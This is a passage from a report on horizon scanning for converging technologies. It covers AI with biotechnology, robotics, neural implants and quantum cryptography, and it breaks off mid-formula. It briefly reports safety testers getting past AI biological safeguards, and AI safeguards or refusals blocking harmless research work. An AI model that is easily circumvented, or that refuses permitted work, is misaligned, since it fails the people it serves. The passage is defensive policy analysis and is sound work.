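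Only two of the 16 possible futures pass the test, one in which all four technologies advance fast and one in which all four advance slowly. Because all the scores are positive, the technologies can only rise or stall together. The table leaves out anything that might stop one of them, such as a rule requiring DNA companies to screen their customers. It also leaves out the chips and investment that drive most progress in AI. The test is not much use until a team adds such factors, but each addition requires more scores, and the number grows from 12 for four technologies to 380 for 20.

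Critics often say the method makes expert guesses look like measurements. If one persuasive panel member lowered AI's effect on robots from 3 to 1, AI's total influence would fall from joint highest to joint lowest. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) addresses this by recording a confidence level for each judgement and running the analysis repeatedly with slightly different scores, so a team can see which conclusions hold across the runs. The paper also replaces the human experts with simulated ones, which saves time but brings back the problem that language models draw on past writing.

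### What twenty experts could name

A simpler approach is to ask experts which technologies they expect to combine. *Securing converged technologies* (Dwyer and Brough, 2025), a study funded by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, did this for cyber security. In January and February 2025, Andrew Dwyer interviewed 16 experts for about an hour each, and four others attended a three-hour workshop. Most worked in cyber security policy, computer science or defence.

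The experts found it difficult to identify technologies that might combine. They named 20 kinds of technology, all of which already appeared in strategy documents from NATO or the European Union. Twenty technologies can form 190 pairs, but the experts named only nine, most often AI with quantum technologies, and nobody named a combination of three or more. They were also hesitant about dates, and one said "I don't think we could have foreseen" ChatGPT's effect on security.

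The experts were more comfortable discussing what leads people to adopt a combination, such as competition between states, companies' desire for profit and people's daily habits. Six of them brought up the smartphone, which needed mobile internet, app stores and a change in manners as well as good hardware. One warned against "flat pack" futures, in which planners combine technologies by formula without asking who will use the result.

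Dwyer and Brough recruited 19 of their 20 participants from their own professional network, and all 20 worked in universities or had done so in the past five years. The researchers say the findings don't generalise, and that cyber security specialists alone are not the best people to identify new combinations. A panel that included a biologist and a robot engineer might well have done better. Still, the participants were well qualified and mostly repeated lists that governments had already published, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on a workshop.

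The study recommends a permanent task force of people from many disciplines, focused on technologies that are close to use. This focus would make the task force's judgements more reliable, because people can see what a nearly finished product does, but it would also leave less time to act.

### Too many combinations to check

The experts have difficulty partly because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. A list of n technologies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three.

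| Technologies on the list | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 230 | 26,335 | 2,001,460 |
| 238 | 28,203 | 2,218,636 |

A panel can discuss 28 pairs of domains in a day or two, but a domain such as "AI" or "robotics" is too broad to say much about. Once scanners divide the domains into components, there are too many pairs to review. At ten minutes each, 28,203 pairs would take one person nearly three working years.

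The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, identified 23 combinations of technologies from a starting list of 238 components. Experts and a survey of executives helped pick eight domains: AI, computing, engineering biology, robotics, advanced materials, spatial intelligence, energy and quantum technologies. The team divided these into components and rated the maturity of each on a four-stage scale, from experimental to commodity. It then built combinations and kept those that several industries were already using. The 23 include swarms of robots, digital copies of factories and intelligent power grids. Most contain more than two components.

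The last filter suits the report's readers, who are mainly business leaders deciding where to invest. It is counterproductive for early warning because it removes any combination that is new, confined to one industry or useful mainly to criminals. The search also excludes any combination that depends on something outside the eight domains.

The final list is also suspiciously even, with three combinations in each of seven domains and two in the eighth, computing. Technologies rarely develop so evenly, so the wish for a balanced report may have influenced the choice.

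The World Economic Forum also concludes that the best combinations tend to join a new technology with a mature one. This is plausible, since ChatGPT put a fairly new kind of model behind an ordinary web page. But the filter could have produced the same pattern by itself, because combinations made only of experimental parts are unlikely to be in use across several industries, so few would have passed it.

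### Looking for shared bottlenecks

Scanners can avoid assessing every pair of technologies by asking what holds each one back. Four common bottlenecks are data, skills, equipment and cost. If a team asks whether AI is about to remove each of these bottlenecks for each of 238 components, it has 952 questions to answer instead of 28,203 pairs to assess. Technologies that share a bottleneck are likely to speed up together when it is removed, even if nobody has yet thought of combining them.

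The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026), a follow-up to the earlier report, supports this approach. It finds that each of five combinations in use, including surgical robots and automated laboratories, eased some bottlenecks and created others, often where software connects to physical equipment. A combination spreads when it removes an important bottleneck without creating another that is just as bad. Electric cars existed in the late 19th century but stalled for decades because batteries were poor and drivers had nowhere to charge them. A scanner who relied only on the date of the first electric car would have predicted their spread about a century too early.

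Biofoundries are automated facilities that use robots and AI to design, build and test biological parts. They are a good test of the method because they combine most of the technologies in the matrix above. The middle column of this table draws on the OECD's account of what limits such facilities, and the last column is a judgement about AI.

| Bottleneck | The problem now | Can AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
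| Data | Few common standards for quality or sharing | Partly. It can tidy existing records but can't supply measurements nobody has made |
| Skills | Few people understand AI, automation and molecular biology | Largely, if it can explain the unfamiliar parts and write the robots' instructions |
| Equipment | A large investment before work starts | No, though it can help to keep machines busy |
| Running costs | Staff and maintenance, a bigger long-term problem than the initial investment | Partly. It can reduce failed experiments and staff time but not repairs |

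If these judgements are right, AI will let more people design biological parts well before it makes building and testing them cheap. A scanner would therefore expect designs to pile up faster than test results, and would watch laboratory prices and waiting times as well as new AI models. The matrix gave no such guidance, because it showed that AI and robots would help cloud laboratories but not what might still hold those laboratories back.

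In one example the OECD cites, an autonomous AI-driven system at the University of Wisconsin–Madison engineered proteins three to six times as fast as the university's human researchers. This shows what is possible with the right equipment, which many laboratories don't have.

The method requires a scanner to know what the bottlenecks are. In 2021, a good list would have included the skill needed to use GPT-3, and a scanner might have asked what would happen if anyone could use it by typing into a box. That question is much easier to think of now. Some bottlenecks also protect people, which matters to a security team. A shortage of skilled biologists slows medical research, but it also limits how many people could make something dangerous.

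### When a claim about convergence can be wrong

One of the experts in the British study dismissed talk of convergence as "kind of empty words". The complaint has some force, because no result could count against a claim such as "AI and biotechnology are converging". A single joint paper seems to confirm it, and if there are no products, its supporters could say that convergence just hasn't happened yet.

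Public funding makes the problem worse because it gives researchers a reason to describe their projects as convergence. Israel, for example, plans to spend about $400 million over a decade on a National Bioconvergence Program. A scanner who counts the word "convergence" in abstracts may therefore be measuring the availability of grants rather than how often technologies are being combined.

A testable claim has to name the technologies, the task, a level of success and a date. A scanner might predict that "by the end of 2028, at least three commercial cloud laboratories will let a customer describe a standard protein experiment in ordinary English, and will complete at least 80 per cent of such requests without a technician rewriting the instructions." In January 2029, anyone with access to the laboratories' records could check whether this was true.

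Even a correct forecast of this kind doesn't show that the combination mattered, because one of the technologies might have produced the whole gain. A researcher can test this by comparing results with neither technology, each alone, and both together. Suppose a laboratory tests 10 designs a week by hand, 20 with robots, 12 with AI planning, and 40 with robots and AI together. Robots alone add 10 and AI alone adds 2, so their separate gains would bring the total to 22. The other 18 come from the combination. If the laboratory tested only 22 with both, each technology would still be useful, but the result wouldn't meet the definition of convergence.

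The OECD's two processes, co-evolution and fusion, need different evidence. If two fields are co-evolving, progress in each should speed up after an advance in the other, and by more than in similar fields without that help. For fusion, a scanner could look for degree courses, journals and job titles that belong to neither of the original fields. These signs appear late, so they are more useful for checking old claims of fusion than for making new ones.

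Scanners should also publish some of the combinations they reject. If the World Economic Forum had listed 23 rejected combinations as well as the 23 it chose, readers could check in 2030 which group had grown more. Huang and colleagues come closer to this standard than most, because they name exact combinations and give each a probability. One of their most confident forecasts, at 92 per cent, is that organic chemistry will combine with genetic engineering. Later patents could prove this wrong, but few chemists would be surprised if it came true.

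## Generative AI and biotechnology

Governments and AI companies watch AI's combination with biotechnology more closely than any other, mainly because the worst case is so bad. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, partnered with the Munich Security Conference to run an exercise for senior leaders. In the fictional scenario, extremists used AI to help engineer a virus that infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. O'Prey and Teran report in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that technical experts and counter-terrorism professionals found this scenario plausible enough to want action soon.

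A software fix can reach customers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months even when everything goes well. Biological knowledge is also hard to separate into safe and dangerous parts. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher warning that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Another expert feared "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", meaning a jump like the one in April that broke the trend AISI had tracked in AI hacking capabilities.

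Some companies have put more effort into biological safeguards than into almost any others. AISI's testers got past those of one leading system in 10 minutes, and those of another, released six months later, in more than seven hours.

Early work on AI and biosecurity distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological AI tools. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, traces this distinction to a 2023 paper by Jonas Sandbrink. Language models "raise the floor" by giving novices easier access to expert knowledge. Biological AI tools, which are trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems, "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do things they could not do before. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known of these tools.

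This made it easy for horizon scanners to divide the work. One group could test whether chatbots helped beginners, while another listed the specialised tools and judged what experts could do with each.

### An index of biological tools

The most thorough list of AI-enabled biological tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how the researchers built it. They defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and found 890 tools in the scientific literature. Experts suggested 196 more, and a targeted search added 45. More than a sixth of the 1,131 tools came from experts, which suggests that a literature search alone would have left large gaps.

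The team then picked out 367 tools that might be at the frontier of their field and cut these to a "minimal set" of 57, chosen to cover a range of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. It scored each tool on those capabilities, its maturity and how easily people could get it, then combined the scores into a single rating.

Thirteen tools were rated "Red", meaning that the team recommended action. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning that each needs a closer look, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the Red tools (over 60 per cent) are open source.

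The number of dangerous tools among the 1,131 is probably more than 13 but far fewer than 260. Applying the Red share, 23 per cent, to the whole field gives about 260, which is probably much too high because the team deliberately selected tools near the frontier. The total of 13 excludes the other 310 shortlisted tools, which have no rating. Some of these may well be near-copies of Red tools, because a team that selects for variety will tend to leave out a tool that closely resembles one it has already picked.

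A combined score can also hide why a tool is worrying. Suppose an index averages three scores out of 5. A tool with 5 for capability, 2 for maturity and 2 for availability averages 3, the same as a tool with 3 for everything. If the first tool's developers then publish it for anyone to download, its availability rises to 5 and its average to 4, although its capability and maturity haven't changed. An official needs to see the separate scores, since restricting access might reduce the risk from the first tool but do little about the second.

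Controls designed for frontier models may not work on these tools. Developers in 24 countries produced the 57 finalists, and many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data. Righetti and colleagues cite Boltz-1, an open-source model that three graduate students built in four months and that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. Others need to test these tools for biosecurity risks because developers rarely do. Righetti and colleagues report such tests in fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed them.

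### What continuous tracking adds

Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Such a list goes out of date quickly, so RAND is building a successor that it plans to update continuously. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the design. Software will eventually search the web for new tools in close to real time. A language model trained for the subject will read the technical descriptions and screen the tools, and experts will then review those that seem most important.

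The public will see summaries, while trusted government users get the detailed assessments. This makes the ratings harder for outsiders to check, but a detailed public ranking of dangerous tools could help someone find one. RAND is also planning a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from the features and release plans a developer enters. It will suggest safeguards but won't certify that a tool is safe.

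An observatory can record change, which a single index can't. If the developers of an Amber tool publish its weights in March, its rating can rise that month instead of at the next edition. With enough dated entries, RAND could also measure how long it takes for an open copy of a private tool to appear, much as AISI does for hacking. Boltz-1 came out six months after AlphaFold 3, and its developers trained it with a quarter of the computing power. One pair of tools is too few to show a pattern, but fifty would give governments a rough idea of how long they have before an open copy appears.

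Automated screening is prone to false alarms because Red tools are rare. A first screening based only on what developers have written may also miss dangers they didn't notice or chose not to mention. RAND will need to keep its scoring rules stable or rescore old tools when the rules change. Otherwise, a rise in the number of Red tools might only reflect stricter scoring.

### Two editions of the same scan

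NTI tracks the whole field instead of rating individual tools. According to its *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, it publishes a scan every six months based on research papers, company disclosures, input from 10 to 20 experts and comments from a working group. It invites both previous and new experts, which makes consecutive editions easier to compare.

The first edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran), drew on 21 experts in late 2025, and NTI published it in March 2026. The second, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covered developments up to the start of April, and NTI published it in May.

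| Subject | Winter 2025–2026 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein and genome models | Rapid advances, though experts disagreed about whether genome models were revolutionary or underwhelming | Better tools, but no fundamental change |
| AI agents | Agents starting to use biological software | Coding agents make computational biology much more accessible, but some experts saw companies pause other integration |
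| Automated laboratories | Much better automation expected within 6 to 18 months | One large demonstration, but most facilities can automate only specific workflows |
| Data | Scarce, messy and biased towards well-studied biology | Still a bottleneck, and increasingly private |
| Policy | Safeguards voluntary, with no universal standards | A bipartisan US bill to make DNA companies screen orders and verify customers |

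Teran judged most of the technical progress between the editions to be incremental and thought the policy changes were more important. One of these incremental advances was a protein design tool from the University of Washington that is about ten times as fast as its predecessor, does the work of several specialised models, and is free to download. Experts called this kind of progress refinement, which is fair if the question is whether the science is new. A scanner estimating how many people can design proteins might give more weight to the tool's speed and free availability.

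The verdict was soon out of date. Progress in biological tools may have been steady through the spring, but the language models that people use to run them improved abruptly. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after Teran's cut-off date, and Teran added a late section headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". On a new test of biological data analysis, Mythos Preview solved 30 per cent of the problems that a panel of experts could not. Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their models could give meaningful help to people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help in developing a new catastrophic weapon.

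The winter predictions are hard to assess because the scans give no probabilities and don't define success. For example, the winter edition predicted that "closed-loop" systems, which design an experiment, run it and use the results to plan the next, would arrive within 6 to 18 months. By the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed and carried out 36,000 experiments in such a loop at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. But the spring edition also reports that laboratories using these systems can't handle the range of tasks a human researcher does, and it puts loops that continually retrain the biological model itself two to five years away. Someone could reasonably count the prediction as right, half right or too early to judge.

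### What AISI measured

AISI's test results are easier to compare over time. For its Trends Report, the institute used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent on the biology questions and 48 per cent on the chemistry questions.

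In 2022, models scored about 40 per cent below the biology experts. They overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models got about 61 per cent of the marks, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

Experts who average 38 per cent on a broad test may do much better in their own specialities, so a model that beats that average doesn't necessarily beat a specialist. But METR (2026) cites a separate test that allowed for this, in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions chosen from their own specialities.

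Troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed, is also where AISI found the largest gap between models and experts. Experts scored 44 per cent on the biology questions, while the best models scored a little over 80 per cent. AISI then added photographs like those a confused beginner might take in a laboratory. The models' answers to these questions were far worse than a PhD student's advice until mid-2025, when models outscored the experts for the first time.

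AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders mark each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks something essential and wouldn't work. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. To check the marking, AISI tested selected protocols in a laboratory.

An AISI study of people without a scientific background compared those who used a frontier model to write a protocol with those who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be about 54 per cent, with an interval of 41 to 66 per cent.

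There is less evidence from practical work. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't show that using the model more caused the success, because keen and careful people may both use it more and do better work. AISI gave no figures for these studies and said it hoped to publish more of them later. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI does not appear to have published newer chemistry and biology scores.

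### Studies that find little effect

Other researchers have found that AI makes little difference, and some think the field draws strong conclusions from weak evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has warned that people could overstate the threat or miss it. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* says that scientists and policymakers still don't fully understand how capable frontier models are in biology or how much harm they might enable. Several experts in NTI's spring scan said the field produces many test scores but hasn't decided what level of risk is acceptable, so nobody knows which score should trigger action.

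The best-known negative result is a RAND study published in January 2024, which found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack.

In the summer of 2025, METR's researcher worked with a group called Active Site on the largest laboratory trial, recruiting 153 novices and randomly splitting them into two groups. One half could use leading language models with some safeguards switched off, and the other half had only the internet. Both spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet group.

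So few participants finished the whole sequence that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on it. Results from the individual tasks are more informative. The best estimate was that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made the novices somewhat worse or more than twice as good. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial does rule out a huge effect, and many experts had predicted a larger effect than it found.

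A likely explanation is that laboratory work depends on skill as well as knowledge. Someone with a perfect recipe can still have shaky hands or fail to notice that a sample looks wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. The pilot had about ten participants, too few to settle the question.

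Work done entirely on a computer gives very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The novices with models also did worse than the models alone, so some must have ignored or spoiled good answers. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with biologists, who spent 175 hours on three practical tasks. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three.

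Newer work shows that RAND's 2024 finding is out of date on what models can do on a computer. AISI's finding that models struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish is probably out of date too, although Liu and colleagues used different tasks. The laboratory trial's result has held up better, and Teran's summary of the evidence after the spring scan was still that models give little help at the bench and substantial help with computational biology. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Active Site calls it a snapshot. A government should not assume that a model from late 2026 would help a beginner equally little, or take a high test score as proof that it would help more. It would need to repeat the trial with newer models to find out.

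There also seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists. This gap matters because someone who can already do the practical work needs much less help to become dangerous. Studies of beginners may therefore detect the risk only after AI can already give experienced biologists the help they would need to cause harm.

### When agents run the tools

The early division was based on the assumption that biological tools were too difficult for novices. Many have no simple interface, and users have to choose the right tool, prepare the data, fix errors and interpret the output. AI agents can now do some of this work, and Righetti and colleagues argue that this is blurring the division. Agents raise the floor when they run specialised tools for beginners and raise the ceiling when they let experts try many more designs.

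In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, RAND's Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested the first steps of using such tools by asking seven leading models 61 questions about which tool suits a given job. Each question had an open version and a multiple-choice version with 53 options, which made a correct guess unlikely. The agents could search the web and attempted each version three times. Many scored around 80 per cent on the 32 questions that simply described a function.

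All seven models did worse on the other 29 questions, which described a goal and left the agent to work out what kind of tool would help. Closed models often refused questions that carried some risk, which explains some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote different questions for the two sets, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of context alone.

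The researchers then asked the agents to operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as high priority. The agents had to navigate each tool's code, work out what information they needed and run a simple task. They succeeded, though most did not do so every time. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, and failures often came from mishandled data or mistakes in working autonomously. These are largely software problems, and agents have improved fastest at software, so the reliability figures will probably go out of date sooner than the biology.

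Lee and colleagues did all their work on computers and didn't check whether the designs would function, so none of this shows that an agent can design something dangerous. They say their tests cover only the earliest stages, and conclude that agents' design abilities now need closer testing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, reaches a similar view in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The brief concludes that combining agents with biological tools could lower barriers for beginners and increase the maximum harm experts could cause. It adds that the combination may have abilities that neither part shows when tested alone. The brief relies mostly on expert opinion and describes many of the dangers as possibilities. Still, the Forum's members sell these agents and would have little reason to exaggerate the risk.

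A tool's rating can therefore change even if the tool itself does not. Beginners may be able to use a program in June that only specialists could use in January, because a better agent has come out. Testing the index's 57 tools with seven models would involve 399 tool-model pairs, and each new model would add 57 more. Retesting only the 13 Red tools would reduce that to 13 pairs for each new model.

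It is also unclear who should do this. The Forum accepts that its members can't monitor biological tools more broadly, and many tool developers are small academic teams with no access to unreleased frontier models. RAND's observatory will rate tools and AISI mainly tests models, so someone still has to test the two together.

Agents may also help build biological tools, which would weaken the division further. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information, and considered what this meant for access controls.

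How much faster new tools would then appear depends on whether programming or data is the main bottleneck. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public database it was trained on cost around $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If data is also the main expense for other tools, cheaper programming will make little difference without new measurements, and horizon scanners should watch for new datasets as closely as new models. But one of the experts Teran consulted thought that biology already had all the data it needed and lacked only "something smart enough to connect the dots". If so, better agents could speed up progress even without new data.

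### Medicine, detection and defence

Scans of AI and biology also track benefits, often from the same tools. Researchers have used AI to design proteins that bind to their targets about as strongly as antibody drugs. In 2025, a biological AI model generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible treatment. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, with the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among its early partners. Pfizer has agreed to let the developers of Boltz train models on its private data.

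A drug company that shares valuable data presumably expects the tool to work, but the deal doesn't show that patients will get a new drug sooner. The tool may also disappear from public view. According to NTI's spring scan, Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, does not give outsiders access to its latest models. This may prevent some misuse, but it makes it harder for governments to know what the models can do.

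Researchers told Teran that the safeguards on coding agents often get in the way of harmless work. If a horizon scan covers only dangers, officials may tighten those safeguards without noticing the useful work they block, including research on vaccines and treatments that would be needed in an outbreak.

AI can also help detect a disease early, as the UK Health Security Agency's searches for outbreak reports show. O'Prey and Teran want scientists and security agencies to use it much more in preparing for pandemics. A RAND report from August 2026 treats preparedness as a deterrent, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). An attacker has less to gain if health services can spot an outbreak in days and contain it. Better detection would also help against natural diseases, so a government could justify paying for it even if the more alarming forecasts about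 AI proved wrong.

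## Generative AI with robotics, neural implants and quantum computing

Most industrial robots do one job in one place, such as welding the same joint on every car, and an engineer has to reprogram them before they can do anything else. A model trained on language, images and movement could let one robot attempt many tasks, including some that nobody programmed. *On the Horizon* (2026), a scan by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), identifies two main ways to build such a robot.

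Engineers can control a robot by giving separate jobs to existing models. Suppose someone asks the care robot in the health ministry's horizon scan to fetch the blue mug. A vision-language model, which interprets images, identifies a mug and a box of pills on the table. A language model breaks the request into steps, and other software turns each step into movements. But the plan may not allow for a mug that is out of reach or slipping from the gripper. Passing information between the models also takes time, and someone may move the mug before the plan is ready.

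A newer approach is to train a single vision-language-action model. During training, the model receives camera images, instructions and recordings of the movements that carried them out, and learns to predict the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word. In use, it produces a small movement, takes in a new image and predicts the next movement, so it can adjust if an object moves. Developers start with data from many kinds of robots and tasks, then add a modest amount for a particular job. GAO reports that robots with recent models have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms whose layout they did not know in advance.

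Data is one bottleneck in robotics. Much of the text for language models was already on the internet, but people have to record most robot movements deliberately. If a person steering a robot by hand can record 30 demonstrations an hour, a million would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 20 working years. Simulations are cheaper, but they don't exactly reproduce physical details such as how a wet mug slips.

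Reliability is another problem, because errors add up over a long task. Suppose tidying a kitchen takes 20 steps and the robot completes each one 95 per cent of the time. If it can't recover from mistakes, it will finish the job only about 36 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent per step, it will fail nearly one time in five. Some failures could also hurt people, for example if a robot loses power while holding something heavy. Researchers told GAO that their field puts more effort into performance than into making robots fail safely.

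Hardware also limits what robots can do, even with better AI models. Many sensors have become smaller and cheaper, but GAO found that force sensors for joints and pressure sensors for hands are still expensive or largely ineffective for tasks that need a strong grip or a gentle touch. Better hardware can sometimes reduce the need for AI. Engineers at the Swiss university EPFL built a robot called GOAT that changes shape so that it can roll downhill and drive on flat ground, which takes much simpler software than walking on two legs. Horizon scanning that covers only new AI models would miss this kind of progress.

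### GO-Science's robotics assessment

After ChatGPT's release, GO-Science assessed robotics using information up to December 2024, according to the UK government's *Rapid Technology Assessment*. techUK's *Government publishes Rapid Tech Assessments for Robotics & Humanoids* (2025) reported that GO-Science published the assessment in March 2025, together with one on humanoid robots. The team consulted more than 40 experts and analysed publications, patents and private investment.

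To distinguish hype from what is feasible, GO-Science asked what would have to happen before a promising idea worked in practice, and what could slow it down. These questions drew attention to robot data, supply chains and finance. GO-Science also noted that AI in robotics is not new and that some robots don't need it.

GAO's scan came out 16 months after GO-Science's cut-off date, so it is a partial check on the four conclusions in GO-Science's article for techUK.

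| GO-Science's conclusion | What GAO reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Britain has varied robotics expertise and highly influential research | Nothing either way, since GAO writes for the US Congress |
| AI could make robots much more adaptable, autonomous and easy to set up | Robots have cleaned unfamiliar rooms, which supports this |
| AI and robotics both need more research, including robot-specific data and models | Such models now exist, but they can still misread their surroundings, and touch sensors remain weak |
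| Benefits depend on adoption by industry, and Britain faces obstacles | The economic effects of wide adoption are still uncertain |

The technical conclusions have held up well, but the conclusion about adoption is harder to judge. The UK government's *Summary Report Robotics*, from GO-Science, cites sales of 205,000 professional service robots in 2023, up 30 per cent in a year. Few of those robots can have used the new models, so the growth is weak evidence of what generative AI adds.

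The summary also calls it "highly likely" that robots will keep spreading into new sectors until 2030, particularly if costs fall and dexterity improves. On the British government's probability yardstick, which links such phrases to percentages, "highly likely" would mean 80 to 90 per cent. But robots were already spreading into new sectors, so the forecast would be hard to get wrong.

Neither organisation's work covers robots shown since spring 2026, and AI changes a lot in eight months. A stricter check would use end-of-year data on prices, repeat orders and success rates in ordinary homes.

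### How GAO chose three technologies

GAO looks about ten years ahead. Its scientists and engineers look for technologies that are maturing quickly but may not yet have attracted popular attention. They avoid counting trending terms, because GAO thinks this works mainly for technologies that are nearly mature. They then review the literature and interview experts (11 for the 2026 edition). For each technology, they write a scenario and work out its social, technological, environmental, economic and regulatory effects.

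In 2026 GAO chose general-purpose robots, neural implants and orbital debris removal. It sees all three moving from specialised to general use, with AI contributing to each.

This criterion could be useful for early warning. In 2020 it might have picked out GPT-3, because one model could translate, summarise and answer questions, jobs that had usually needed separate programs. But the criterion is rather loose. Debris removal qualifies because systems designed for a few large objects may lead to systems for many small ones, which is arguably the same job on a different scale. General-purpose robots were already getting attention, since GO-Science had published its two assessments a year earlier. GAO says the scan was not meant to be exhaustive, so a technology's absence from it means little.

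### Reading signals from the brain

A neural implant is a device that surgeons place on or beneath the surface of the brain. More than 200,000 people have received one that stimulates the brain, for example to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. By September 2024, fewer than 70 people had used an implant that reads brain signals, all in clinical trials.

AI helps mainly with this second kind of implant. The device measures brain signals, software works out what the user is trying to do, and a computer or other machine does it. The software used to need slow calibration to each user's brain signals, but AI can now predict the user's intentions in real time. In 2025 a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis, used a wireless implant to send a text message, turn on the lights, feed his dog and start a robot vacuum cleaner.

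GAO's scan covers non-medical implants that let healthy people control drones, translate languages or communicate brain to brain. It notes that implants that use a language model to help paralysed people type might also help other people work faster. This is possible, but there is much less evidence for it than for medical use. A healthy person would need a better implant to justify surgery than someone who can't use a keyboard and may benefit from even a slow one.

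AI can shorten calibration but can't do much to shorten clinical trials. In 2019, one company began human studies of a flexible implant inserted through a vein in the neck, and six years later people were still using this type only in trials. With so few users, researchers also have few recordings to train their models on. Regulators would have to decide how to weigh the risks of surgery against non-medical benefits, and health insurers' decisions could affect investment.

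Governments have time to deal with the privacy and security risks of neural implants. GAO warns that US health privacy law doesn't cover data collected outside clinical care, so an employer might use an implant to monitor a worker's attention or emotions. Encrypting an implant's signals would make them harder to intercept, but could delay touch sensations enough to make them feel unnatural.

### An AI-discovered quantum algorithm

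To encrypt data, websites and messaging apps rely on methods that let two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. Older methods such as RSA depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can store encrypted messages now and try to read them later.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore chosen replacements meant to resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM for setting up secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits.

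Both standards rely on puzzles about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. One version of the puzzle hides secret numbers in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 4 and y = 7, so that 3x + y = 19 and x + 2y = 18. These equations are easy to solve, but if someone adds 1 to the first total and subtracts 1 from the second, the same method gives 4.6 and 6.2, which round to 5 and 6 instead of 4 and 7. It is easy to try other nearby numbers when there are only two unknowns, but nobody knows a practical way to find the secret when there are hundreds.

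To save space and time, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which the numbers in the equations follow a pattern. For example, if one row is (3, 1, 4, 2), the next is (−2, 3, 1, 4). Each number moves one place to the right, and the last returns to the front with its sign changed. A block of 256 rows then needs 256 numbers instead of 65,536. However, an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

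*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an internal research version of Claude found a quantum algorithm that does this. Anthropic published four papers with computer-checked proofs. One describes the attack, and the other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which have no such pattern but are less efficient. Anthropic reported no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers.

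### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA still stand

Researchers describe an attack by how its cost grows as the puzzle gets bigger. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays the same, the cost of the new attack grows roughly like this:

cost = n^(c × log n)

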